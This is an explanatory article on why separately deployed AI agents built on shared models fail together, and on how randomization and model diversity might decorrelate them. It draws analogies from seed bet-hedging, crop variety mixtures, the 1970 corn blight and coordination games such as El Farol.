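# Deliberate randomization to keep independently deployed AI agents from failing together

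## Why separately deployed AI agents fail together

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf, such as by answering customers, placing orders, trading shares or moving data between machines. Its operator is the person, firm or public body that deploys it and bears the consequences. The provider is the company that supplies the underlying model. Because many operators rely on a few providers, their agents can end up acting as a group even though nobody intended it. The agents' failures are correlated when they coincide more often than they would if each agent failed independently. One family of remedies deliberately adds randomness by having agents wait a random time before acting, choose at random between nearly equal options, or run on different models.

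Suppose a thousand companies rent servers in the same data center. Each uses an agent built on the same model to monitor its servers and move its work to a shared backup site if necessary. The network stalls for three seconds, and all thousand agents receive the same timeout message at about the same moment. They may all mistake the stall for a hardware failure and move everything unnecessarily. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) describes a smaller case in which three monitoring agents from one model family misinterpret a passing timeout as a hardware failure and trigger a needless failover (a switch to backup equipment). If the data center really is going down, moving is the right decision for each company, but the backup site collapses because all thousand arrive in the same second.

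Agents make a shared error when they give the same wrong answer to the same input. The collapse of the backup site is an example of crowding, in which a good choice for one agent becomes a bad one because many agents make it at once.

Both appear in the general literature on AI risk, though mostly as concerns. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that because only well-funded companies can train the best models, a few similar models are likely to power many agents, which then share security holes, biases and ways of failing. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Their six failure modes include "monoculture collapse", in which agents on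 similar models fail on the same inputs, and "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes. But they assume that one organization controls all the agents, and leave separately governed agents to future work. This is a large omission because a single organization can examine all its agents and change some of them, while the thousand companies in the data center may not know of each other.

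Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that evidence from deployed agents is still limited. Most of the numbers below come from experiments and simulations.

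### Shared error and crowding

A shared error is wrong whatever the other agents do. A company whose agent misread the timeout would have moved its servers for nothing even if it had been the only one. Making each of the thousand agents wait a random time of up to a minute would spare the backup site by spreading out the moves, but they would still be needless unless the network recovered during the wait and the agents checked again. To reduce the error itself, some agents have to read the timeout differently, which they may do if they run on other models or draw on other data. Crowding can happen even when every agent has judged the facts correctly, and it ends once the agents spread out, even if they are identical copies.

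Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, produced crowding in laboratory populations of fifty agents, all on one OpenAI model. Every day, each agent chose between two identical roads. A road took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on it, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers would see it and switch, about 96% of the agents used the same road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. They rarely did, and all ten populations were still crowded onto one road after 100 rounds.

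A single driver could sensibly expect the others to switch, but that expectation was false once all fifty agents acted on it. If every agent had ignored the message and flipped a fair coin, the expected average would have been 60.8 minutes.

The size of the effect depended on the model. Agents on Claude Haiku and Gemini shifted in the same direction but did not converge on one road. Groups of twenty people who read the same words stayed close to an even split.

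In markets, shared error and crowding tend to occur together, because a wrong belief leads agents to sell and their selling moves the price. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market for one stock in which language-model agents traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents had a sound signal of the stock's value, adding more of them brought the price closer to that value. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments each round claiming that the signal was 25 to 30% too high. In a market of only these agents, the gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times the gap with random traders alone.

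Agents that act alike are sometimes acting correctly, so neither herd behavior nor algorithmic monoculture is necessarily a failure. Herd behavior means many agents acting alike, whether they copy each other or respond in the same way to the same signal. Algorithmic monoculture means many decision-makers using the same algorithm, or algorithms built from the same parts, and it is one cause of herd behavior. The danger, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), is that errors that would have been peculiar to one decision-maker become systemic. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021, in a result that Ross and colleagues cite, that a shared algorithm can lower welfare even when it is the better one for each user.

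### Where the correlation comes from

The most obvious reason separately deployed agents fail together is that they run the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 18,000 test missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the missions in which at least one failed. Some of that overlap may come from the handoff, since the first agent's mistakes can cause the second to fail. But the association between their failures weakened significantly when the second agent ran a different model, so the shared model accounts for part of it.

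Buying from another provider may not remove the overlap, because models learn from much the same data. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, a short explainer, warns that systems "notionally built on different AI models can still form a monoculture". Hammond and colleagues add that models may come to learn from other models' output, which would pass one model's tendencies on to the next.

Agents that differ thoroughly can also act alike because they face the same conditions. Ross and colleagues separate this effect from the effect of the model. They take the part of each agent's behavior that the true signal does not explain and split its variance into a component shared within a model family (a), one shared by every agent in the market (p), and one specific to each agent (e). The correlation between two agents is then (a + p)/(a + p + e) if they come from the same family and p/(a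 + p + e) if they come from different families. Mixing families removes a from the numerator but leaves p. In their simulated market, p arose mainly because all agents started with the same portfolio and so ran out of cash or stock at similar times.

Agents can also fail together because they share trigger rules, which are fixed instructions to act when some number crosses a threshold. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, modeled AI agents that manage the savings of private clients. Some of these agents cut their holdings when recent price swings exceeded a target, and some halved them after a 15% loss. In the simulation, these rules caused market-wide selling that grew with the number of agents, but not when more clients relied on the same model. Agents with the same rules all cut their holdings across the board on the same day, while sharing opinions mostly leads agents to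 move money from one stock to another, which crowds particular stocks.

Kohli's result comes from a simulation and depends on how the simulation represents trading, but the mechanism is older than AI. In October 1987 investors held $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling by formula as prices fell. In August 2007 quantitative funds that held similar positions sold them at the same time.

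Lastly, agents may observe each other. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), teams of agents solved hard arithmetic problems separately and then read their teammates' answers. Agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78, where 1 means that all agents give the same answer. Separately deployed agents seldom read each other's answers, but they do notice each other's effects on prices, queues and travel times, and that can be enough to make them act alike. Ezaki and colleagues also ran their road game with no daily message, so that each agent knew only its own recent trips. Almost every agent changed roads every morning. The crowd moved back and forth together, and trips averaged 96 minutes.

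### How many agents a correlated crowd is worth

A standard piece of statistics measures how much all this costs. Represent each agent's choice or error by a number with variance σ², the average squared distance of that number from its mean. Let ρ be the pairwise correlation, the average correlation between two agents: 0 if they are uncorrelated, 1 if they always match. The variance of the sum of N such numbers contains σ² once for each agent and ρσ² once for each ordered pair of agents, of which there are N(N − 1). Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

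σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

This variance is σ²/N when ρ is 0, so a large crowd's errors nearly cancel, and σ² when ρ is 1, so the crowd varies as much as one agent. Ross and colleagues write the same quantity as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N. Adding agents shrinks only the second term. When they tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios, the first term was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model (0.021).

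The effective number of agents is the number of uncorrelated agents whose average would vary as much as that of the real group. Setting σ² divided by this number equal to the variance above gives

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians know this correction as the Kish design effect, from 1965 work on samples whose members resemble each other. For 1,000 agents with ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.5 = 500.5, so the effective number of independent agents is 1,000 / 500.5, or just under 2. A million agents would also count as about two, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Lowering the correlation helps far more than adding agents. At ρ = 0.1 the thousand agents count as about ten, and at ρ = 0.01 as about 91.

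Correlations this large occur in practice. Kohli estimates that, at today's market shares, the investment views of chatbot-based advisers are equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent decision-makers, however many clients the advisers serve. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten automated judges (five language models, each prompted in two ways) provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

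The formula also explains the coin flips on the two roads. In that game, the average trip takes 60 minutes plus 160 times the average squared distance between a road's share of drivers and one half. For fifty independent coin flips, that average is 0.25/50, or 0.005, which adds 0.8 minutes. If the flips had a correlation of 0.5, the average trip would take about 80 minutes, and at a correlation of 1 it would take 100. A dispatcher who sent exactly 25 drivers down each road would bring the average down to 60 minutes. Independence therefore limits crowding less well than central assignment, but the difference here is only 0.8 minutes, and independence needs no dispatcher.

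An effective number describes spread but doesn't measure accuracy. If every agent consistently errs in the same direction, the average may hardly vary and still be wrong. An average correlation also doesn't show which agents fail together. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority votes become less reliable.

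### When independence helps and when it hurts

Less correlation sounds like a plain improvement. Whether it is one depends on how the harm arises.

Suppose five agents each fail 5% of the time. If their failures are fully correlated, either all five fail or none does, so the chance that all fail and the chance that at least one fails are both 5%. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail (the joint failure probability) is 0.05⁵, about 0.00003%, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, about 23%.

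For cases in between, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives a simple model in which all agents share one outcome with probability ρ, and otherwise each has its own. The middle row of the table uses this model.

| Five agents, each failing 5% of the time | All five fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Partly correlated (ρ = 0.5) | 2.5% | 14% |
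| Fully correlated (ρ = 1) | 5% | 5% |

Every row has the same expected number of failures, 0.25 per case. Independence only changes how often failures occur in the same case.

A job applicant screened by five employers' agents needs only one of them to judge the application correctly. The applicant misses out on an interview only if all five fail, which is very rare when they fail independently. But when five agents each hold a copy of the same medical file, one leak is enough to expose the patient. If each agent has a 5% chance of leaking the file, the chance of a leak is 5% when they always fail together and 23% when they fail independently. Making the agents different from one another therefore won't reduce leaks, so the operator has to make them more reliable.

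Bhardwaj and colleagues give exact formulas for two agents that work with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The chance that both fail is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) plus the covariance of their failures, which measures how much they tend to fail together. The chance that both work is p₁p₂ plus the same covariance. Positive correlation therefore helps a chain in which every part must work but hurts a system in which one part backs up another. An operator who multiplies the failure rates of positively correlated agents as if they were independent will trust the backup too much.

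Many harms to third parties lie between these extremes, because the systems that agents share can absorb some failures. Suppose the backup site has room for 100 of the thousand companies, and each agent orders a needless move on 5% of stalls. If the agents are independent, about 50 companies arrive each time, give or take seven, and the site almost never overflows. With ρ = 0.5 in the simple model above, all thousand arrive on one stall in forty. Independence therefore protects the site, but each company still makes the same number of needless moves on average.

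### Three ways to pull agents apart

Injected noise makes an agent's actions or their timing partly random. An agent may wait a random delay, known as jitter, before responding to an event, choose at random among options that look equally good, or act on a threshold slightly different from other agents'. This is meant to make each agent's timing or choice independent of the others'. It doesn't change the agents' judgment, so it is better suited to crowding, where too many agents act at once or choose the same option, than to errors the agents share.

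Agents that select people, proposals or suppliers can use random tie-breaking. Each agent decides clear cases by score and draws lots among candidates whose scores are too close to separate. A borderline candidate's result with one agent is then independent of its result with the others, so the same small misjudgment does not shut that candidate out everywhere.

Using different models is the most direct way to reduce shared errors, provided the models fail on different cases. An input that defeats one agent may then not defeat another. Hammond and colleagues recommend this kind of diversity, along with monitoring for correlated behavior and releasing new models gradually.

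Noise and lotteries work only if each agent generates a new random number for each decision, independently of the other agents. If a thousand agents compute their random delay from the same starting number, they will all wait, say, 7.3 seconds and then reach the backup site together.

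## What crops and wild populations show about diversity

If all the seeds in a patch of desert soil sprout after the first shower and a drought follows, none survives. Similarly, a thousand agents that receive the same timeout message can all make the same bad move. Some desert plants avoid losing all their seeds this way because the seeds sprout at different times, even when they are genetically almost identical. There is a related danger in farming, where the word monoculture comes from, because a fungus that can infect one plant can usually infect a whole field of the same variety.

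### Bet-hedging in seeds

Biologists call it bet-hedging when a lineage gives up some average success in return for steadier success. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) describes two forms. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual takes few risks and does moderately well in most conditions. In diversifying bet-hedging, a single genotype (one set of genes) produces offspring that differ from one another, so a drought or frost does not affect them all alike. The diversifying form is the one that resembles injected noise, because it lowers the correlation between the fates of individuals that are otherwise copies.

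Giving up some average success can improve a population's long-run growth because reproduction multiplies. A population that triples one year and falls to a fifth the next ends up at 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times its original size, even though the average of the two factors is 1.6. Long-run growth follows the geometric mean, which for two equally likely kinds of year is the square root of the product of their growth factors.

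Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. Type A seeds multiply by 3 in a good year and by 0.2 in a bad one, while type B seeds replace themselves in either. A third lineage produces half its seeds as each type every year, whatever happened the year before.

| Lineage | Good year | Bad year | Average | Geometric mean | 1,000 seeds after ten good and ten bad years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All type A | 3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 6 |
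| All type B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Half and half | 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.10 | about 6,200 |

Type A has the highest average but is heading for extinction. Over twenty years, the expected number of type A seeds grows from 1,000 to about 12 million, but nearly all of that expectation comes from the roughly one history in 800 that has at least 17 good years. In three out of four histories, the type A lineage ends up smaller than it began.

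The mixed lineage grows because it divides its seeds between the two types again every year. After a good year, some offspring of the successful type A seeds become type B and are safe from the next bad year. Two separate lineages of 500 seeds each, one all A and one all B, would together start with the same variety as the mixed lineage, but neither would grow. After the same twenty years, the A lineage would have 3 seeds and the B lineage would still have 500.

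The lineage grows slightly faster when somewhat fewer than half of its seeds are type A than with an even split. If a share f of the seeds is type A, a good year and a bad year together multiply the lineage by (1 + 2f)(1 − 0.8f). This product is largest at f = 0.375, where the lineage grows by about 11% a year on average. If f exceeds 0.75, the product is below 1 and the lineage shrinks.

Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, modeled what fraction of an annual plant's seeds should germinate each year when yields vary unpredictably. A fraction g of the seeds germinates, and each produces Y new seeds, where Y depends on the year. The rest stay dormant in the soil, where each survives with probability v. The population therefore multiplies by gY + (1 − g)v each year. If every seed germinates, one year without new seeds wipes out the population. A genotype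 with no dormancy thus has the best average growth rate but dies out the first year reproduction fails, while one that never germinates dies out as its seeds perish (Rees, 1994). The best fraction lies between these extremes, and Cohen derived it for any combination of yields and survival rates.

Abley, Goswami and Locke (2024), in *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development*, ran a direct test on thale cress, a weed that geneticists use as a model plant. They used inbred lines, so the seeds in each batch were nearly identical, and compared lines whose seeds sprout almost together with lines whose seeds sprout over a longer period. Then they heated the plates to about 49°C for half an hour, which kills seedlings but leaves ungerminated seeds unharmed. When the heat came five or eight days after sowing, a larger proportion survived in the variable lines, because the late seeds had not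 yet sprouted. Nothing coordinated the sprouting times, since a single pod from a highly variable line contained the full range and a seed's position in the pod made no difference.

The heat test shows that variation can help, but not that plants evolved it for that reason. Abley and colleagues find some of the strongest evidence for this evolutionary explanation in long-term observations in the Sonoran Desert, where the species whose reproductive success varies most from year to year also keep more of their seeds dormant.

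Variation doesn't always help a lineage, though. Haaland and colleagues cite earlier theory in which it helps only when conditions fluctuate widely compared with what an individual can tolerate (more exactly, when the variance of the best trait value exceeds the squared width of the curve that relates the trait to fitness). With milder fluctuations, the lineage does better if all its members stay close to the value that suits an average year. Farmers mostly want uniformity too. A lettuce that sprouts a few days late is much smaller at harvest, so breeders have selected crops that germinate quickly and together.

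How much variation is best also depends on how far ahead one looks. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated a species that divides its offspring between a rich habitat with occasional catastrophes and a safe one so poor that a population living only there would slowly die out. Geometric-mean fitness was highest with about 85% of the offspring in the risky habitat, but the split with the best chance of survival changed with the number of generations. In another example, a half-and-half mix survived better than either specialist for the first 30 generations, after which one specialist overtook it. The late differences were tiny, and all of those populations were headed for extinction. Still, the geometric mean is a guide to growth, and someone whose main concern is avoiding ruin by a certain date may need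 a different mix.

### Disease in mixed fields

Mixing crop varieties works for a different reason. Resistant plants protect susceptible ones by catching spores that would otherwise reach them. Suppose a diseased plant in a field of one variety infects four others, so the outbreak grows fourfold with each round of infection. In a mixed field where only one plant in five can catch the disease, and the spores land at random, each diseased plant infects 0.8 others on average and the outbreak dies away.

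The best-known trial tested mixed planting against rice blast, a fungal disease, in Yunnan, in southwestern China. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu and colleagues, 2000) describes how farmers planted single rows of glutinous (sticky) rice, which sells well but easily catches blast, between groups of four rows of more resistant hybrid rice. The trial covered 812 hectares in 1998 and 3,342 hectares in 1999, with small single-variety plots for comparison. Blast on the glutinous rice was 94% less severe in the mixed fields than in the single-variety plots, and the glutinous rice yielded 89% more grain for the same number of plants. Because Chinese farmers harvest rice by hand, they could easily keep the two kinds of grain apart, according to PANNA, a North American campaign group on pesticides. ECHOcommunity, a network for agricultural development workers, reports that the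 farmers had stopped spraying fungicide by the end of the two years.

Part of the extra yield probably had causes other than slower spread. The glutinous plants are taller than the hybrids, so they get more light in a mixed field. In 2001 farmers in Sichuan tried the method on more than 3,000 hectares during a drought that kept blast low almost everywhere. Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, reports that the mixed fields still produced half a ton to a ton more per hectare than hybrid rice alone. A rainstorm also flattened the glutinous rice planted alone but not the glutinous rice in the mixtures.

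Later work supports the effect on disease but makes it look less exceptional. *Rice blast control drives yield benefits from variety mixture in rice* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,255 observations from 38 publications and found that mixing cut the odds of disease by 68% on average, by 80% in susceptible glutinous rice and by 34% in the more resistant hybrids. The effect on yield depended on how much disease there was to prevent. Hybrid rice yielded 8% less in a mixture than alone where the hybrid grown alone had no blast, but 6% more where blast was everywhere. The mixed fields also produced 16 to 30% of a full glutinous crop, so farmers got something in return for the lost hybrid rice. Mixing and fungicides each added protection when used together.

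Huang, Döring and Zhao (2024), in *Cultivar mixtures increase crop yields and temporal yield stability globally. A meta-analysis*, report that mixtures had less disease and higher, steadier yields across 12 crop species. These are averages, and a farmer who mixes two varieties at random may not see the same benefits. Pélissier, Ballini and colleagues (2023), in *The genetic identity of neighboring plants in intraspecific mixtures modulates disease susceptibility*, describe pest control by mixtures as highly variable and often unpredictable in the field. Even in Yunnan, some of the combinations the researchers tried gave no protection against blast. The varieties have to differ in the right way, which for blast means that at least one resists the strains of fungus in that field.

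### The corn blight of 1970

In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the corn crop in the United States, a loss of roughly a billion dollars. Farmers had planted many different hybrids from competing seed companies, so the crop would have looked diverse on a list of varieties.

The hybrids shared a type of cytoplasm (the part of the cell outside the nucleus) that breeders used to stop the mother plants from making working pollen. Producing hybrid seed requires keeping the mother plants from pollinating themselves, which companies had done for decades by hiring workers to pull off the tassels, the male flowers, by hand. The new cytoplasm did this without the hand labor. Seeds inherit their cytoplasm from the mother plant, so it passed into hybrid after hybrid, whatever other genes breeders combined with it. By 1970 more than three-quarters of US corn carried it. A new strain of the leaf blight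 fungus made a toxin that specifically attacked plants with this cytoplasm, and the differences in their other genes gave little protection.

The National Academy of Sciences examined the epidemic in *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972) and concluded that the uniformity of major crops left them vulnerable to such epidemics. Researchers in the Philippines had reported nearly a decade earlier that corn with this cytoplasm was unusually prone to leaf blight, but the warning changed little. Each company saved wages by using the cytoplasm, and until 1970 the risk cost them nothing. After the epidemic, the companies returned to ordinary cytoplasm and to pulling tassels.

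This case applies to AI more directly than the other biological cases. Agents from several providers can share training data, a software library or a supplier of search results, just as the hybrids shared their cytoplasm. Counting brand names would not reveal what they share, so an operator who wants to know whether two models are different enough has to check whether they fail on the same inputs.

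### The insurance hypothesis

Yachi and Loreau (1999), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*, used a mathematical model to show that having more species can insure an ecosystem in two ways. It can reduce fluctuations in total production (the buffering effect) and raise average production over time (the performance-enhancing effect).

In a simple example, a meadow planted with one grass produces 10 tons in a wet year and 4 in a dry year, while the same meadow planted with another grass produces 4 and 10. If wet and dry years are equally common, either grass alone averages 7 tons a year, with large swings. If each grass always covers half the meadow, production is 7 tons every year, which is steadier but no higher on average. If whichever grass suits the year spreads over the whole meadow, production is 10 tons every year. If both grasses grow better in wet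 years, growing them together has no benefit.

The insurance therefore depends on species responding differently to the same conditions, which is again the requirement of low pairwise correlation. The higher average also requires the species doing well at the moment to take over most of the production. In Yachi and Loreau's model, the benefit levels off as species are added, and does so sooner when each species' response varies more.

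Experimental support for the hypothesis is mixed. Langenheder, Prosser and Solan (2012), in *Role of functionally dominant species in varying environmental regimes*, cite studies in which greater diversity stabilized ecosystems, destabilized them or had no effect. They also grew five strains of soil bacteria in all 31 possible combinations, some at a constant 22°C and some at temperatures that swung by 4 or 8 degrees either way. Communities with more strains were more active, especially under the larger swings. But much of the gain came from one strain, which became more active as the swings grew, and 86% of the mixtures did no better than the best single strain in them. Diversity was therefore most useful when the best strain was not known in advance, since someone who knew it would have had little reason to add the other four.

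### How far this carries over to AI agents

A plant lineage's success depends on the total result of all its varied seeds. Similarly, a company that runs hundreds of its own agents can accept that some do slightly worse on most days if the others get it through a bad one. The thousand companies in the data center don't pool their results this way. They are like the two separate lineages that ended with 3 seeds and 500, which differed from each other but didn't share their gains. If a company switches to a slightly worse model to add variety, it takes the whole loss in performance, while most of the benefit may go to other companies.

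Even within one company, the arithmetic of bet-hedging applies only when results multiply. A fund whose agents reinvest all its capital is like a lineage, because a heavy loss this month leaves less to invest next month. When a shop's agent answers customers' questions, its mistakes mostly add up instead. Ten wrong answers on Monday don't reduce the number of questions the agent can answer on Tuesday, so the plain average is the right measure unless a day is so bad that it threatens the business. Making that agent more varied would therefore hurt the shop if it also caused more errors.

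The evidence from crop mixtures has a different weakness. Blast spreads from one rice plant to another, and a mixture works by interrupting that spread, but a shared model error doesn't spread between agents. If 200 of the thousand agents run a model that misreads the timeout, all 200 will misread it regardless of what the other 800 run. Mixing models therefore reduces failures only in proportion to the number of agents it moves off the faulty model, whereas in Yunnan the susceptible plants themselves became far healthier because of their neighbors. The 94% is not a forecast of what a mixture of models could do.

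Some AI failures do spread from agent to agent. One agent's selling can lower the price that the next one reacts to, or agents can read each other's answers. In these cases, an agent running a different model between them may stop the error, much as a row of hybrid rice stops spores. When agents share limited capacity, a modest amount of mixing can also have a disproportionate benefit. The backup site in the earlier example has room for 100 companies. If the faulty model runs only 80 of the agents, all 80 needless moves fit, and the site stays up for everyone.

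The insurance hypothesis would apply best to an operator who can switch to whichever model is doing well, just as the better-suited grass spreads over the meadow. Switching this way requires quick and reliable feedback, but in the data center, nobody finds out which agents read the timeout correctly until after the moves.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question the farming analogy more fundamentally. They write that we "shouldn't be convinced" by it alone, and they test the case against monoculture mainly on hiring. A failed crop leaves less food, but when every firm's algorithm rejects the same applicant, somebody else gets the job. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without work whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety.

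They also doubt that a real mixture of algorithms would be as varied as its advocates assume. Models of the benefits usually treat the errors of different algorithms as independent, but actual algorithms learn from overlapping data and receive much the same information about a candidate. The history of farming, including the corn blight, supports this doubt.

Hedden and Raghavan's other reply is that one shared algorithm can contain the variety of many. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, with each firm seeing a candidate's true quality plus random error. Firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that all used one equally noisy estimate. But firms did best when they all used the average of the independent estimates, since each decision then drew on all the information. They concede that building such a combined algorithm may be impractical. Their measure,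 the average quality of the people hired, is reasonable for hiring but leaves out the risk that worries a farmer, which is everything failing at once. Firms that share a combined algorithm make fewer mistakes, but they still make the remaining ones together.

Hedden and Raghavan's perhaps most compelling objection to monoculture, in their view, is that it can hinder learning. They model a long series of people who choose in turn between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. In the monoculture, everyone sees the same record, so early bad luck can make the whole population abandon the better option permanently. In the alternative, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, so one group may keep trying an option that another has abandoned. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, the monoculture is more likely to end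 up wrong about which option is better. They also cite work in which small amounts of randomness, or enough people with different tastes, produce the missing trials without a second algorithm.

This result is strongest where one agent's choice doesn't stop the others from making it too. Hiring is partly protected because only one firm can employ the top candidate, so the rest must choose someone else. The companies in the data center lack this protection, because one company misreading the timeout doesn't make the next company read it correctly.

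## Random choice when agents compete for the same resource

Suppose the data center really is failing this time, and the backup site still has room for only 100 of the thousand companies. About 100 agents need to move and 900 need to wait, even though they all have the same evidence. Game theorists call this an anti-coordination problem, in which agents do well only if they make different choices.

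### Why identical agents cannot take different roles

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two robots that start in the same place, with one charging bay to the left and another to the right. Each bay holds one robot. If both robots run the same deterministic program (one that always gives the same output for the same input), both go left or both go right. A cleverer program doesn't help, because any reasoning that sends one robot left, such as "the other will go right", also sends the other robot left.

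Two identical robots that follow the same deterministic rules cannot break a tie by retrying or by communicating. If they start in the same state, they send each other the same message and end up in the same new state, no matter how many rounds they repeat. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) traces this result to the computer scientist Dana Angluin, who proved in 1980 that processors without names or serial numbers cannot break such a symmetry deterministically.

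Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh showed in 1981 how identical processors connected in a ring can use random draws to choose a leader, provided each is given the total number of processors. Each processor draws a random number and passes it around the ring. The processor with the highest number becomes the leader, and if several tie for the highest, they draw again. The number of rounds has no fixed limit, but the chance that the ties continue forever is zero. A large range of numbers makes ties rare. If a thousand agents each draw one of about 4.3 billion numbers (32 random bits), the chance that any two match is about one in 8,600.

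Patil and colleagues built this idea into teams of software agents. At every step, each agent draws a random number and shares it with its teammates, which determines their ranking. Low-ranked agents take the others into account, while the top-ranked agent considers only the task. In a game that rewards two agents only if they choose different actions, the ranked teams succeeded every time, while identical agents without the ranking succeeded about half the time. When the researchers replaced the ranking with unstructured noise in a simulated combat game, the team won no games. Much of the benefit therefore came from sharing the draws and using them to divide the work.

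The thousand companies can't share their draws if they don't know of each other. Each agent can still draw for itself, but this works less well. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that if N agents choose independently among K targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different targets is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If each agent chooses independently and uniformly at random, the probability that they all choose different targets is one half for two robots and two bays, 2/3 × 1/3, or 22%, for three agents and three targets, and below 0.04% for ten agents and ten targets.

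Agents with names can avoid randomness, but only if they share a rule about what the names mean. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of one language model collect eight balls without both reaching for the same ball. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference. At temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's answers most repeatable, the pairs never finished the task. They did much better when the researchers told each copy to divide the work for the whole team and take the part that matched its role. Across all the tests, this method succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other. The thousand companies also have names, but no rule connects a company's name to its turn at the backup site.

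### El Farol and the minority game

The best-known version of this problem is the El Farol Bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur described in 1994 and named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. In the version in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), an evening at the bar is pleasant unless about 60% or more of the possible customers turn up. Everyone decides independently whether to go, knowing only past attendance. Any forecast that everyone believes proves wrong, because they all go if they expect an empty bar and all stay away if they expect a crowd.

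Arthur gave each simulated customer several simple forecasting rules, such as "the same number as last week" or "the average of the past month". Each customer used whichever rule had recently been most accurate. Attendance stayed near the threshold on average but kept fluctuating. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) write in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* that the variety of rules keeps the customers from getting stuck in wasteful cycles.

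In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the problem to the minority game. An odd number of players choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each player has a few lookup tables, each of which gives a choice for every possible sequence of recent results, and uses the table that would have done best so far. Players can follow their tables without choosing at random, and they still spread out because their tables differ. Differences between agents can therefore replace randomness within each agent.

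People manage such problems fairly well as a group. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites experiments in which the number of people who enter a market comes close to its capacity, although individual choices remain hard to predict. Takata and colleagues placed 20 copies of GPT-4o in a simulated El Farol bar where they could talk to nearby agents, and attendance settled slightly above the limit of 12.

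In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model play El Farol for 20 rounds. The group's total payoff tended to be lower when the agents could see more of each other's past choices. The researchers' explanation is that agents who can see each other's choices react to the same events, so their attendance rises and falls together.

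### Three agents and one place

The simplest random policy makes expected demand equal to capacity. If N agents compete for C places, each agent requests one with probability C/N, and the expected number of requests is N × C/N = C. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, use this policy as their benchmark and work it out for three agents and one place, where each agent requests with probability 1/3:

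- Nobody requests the place with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or 29.6%.
- Exactly one agent requests it with probability 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27, or 44.4%.
- Two or three agents request it, which overloads the system, with probability 7/27, or 25.9%.

The table compares this with other ways of deciding.

| How the three agents decide | Exactly one request | Overload | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
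| All follow a fixed rule that says "request" | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All follow a fixed rule that says "wait" | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Probability 1/3, one draw for all three | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Probability 1/3, independent draws | 44.4% | 25.9% | 29.6% |
| Probability 1/2, independent draws | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Assigned turns | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If the agents all use the same probability and draw independently, 1/3 gives the highest possible chance of exact use. This is still less than half the chance with taking turns, so independent randomization falls short of coordination by much more than it did on the two roads. Each agent also needs a reasonable estimate of C/N, which the companies in the data center may not have.

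When all three agents use the same draw, they still make one request per round on average, but never exactly one, because either all of them request the place or none do. A shared draw is useful only if the agents respond to it differently. For example, if the agents were numbered and a public die showed whose turn it was, exactly one would request the place each round.

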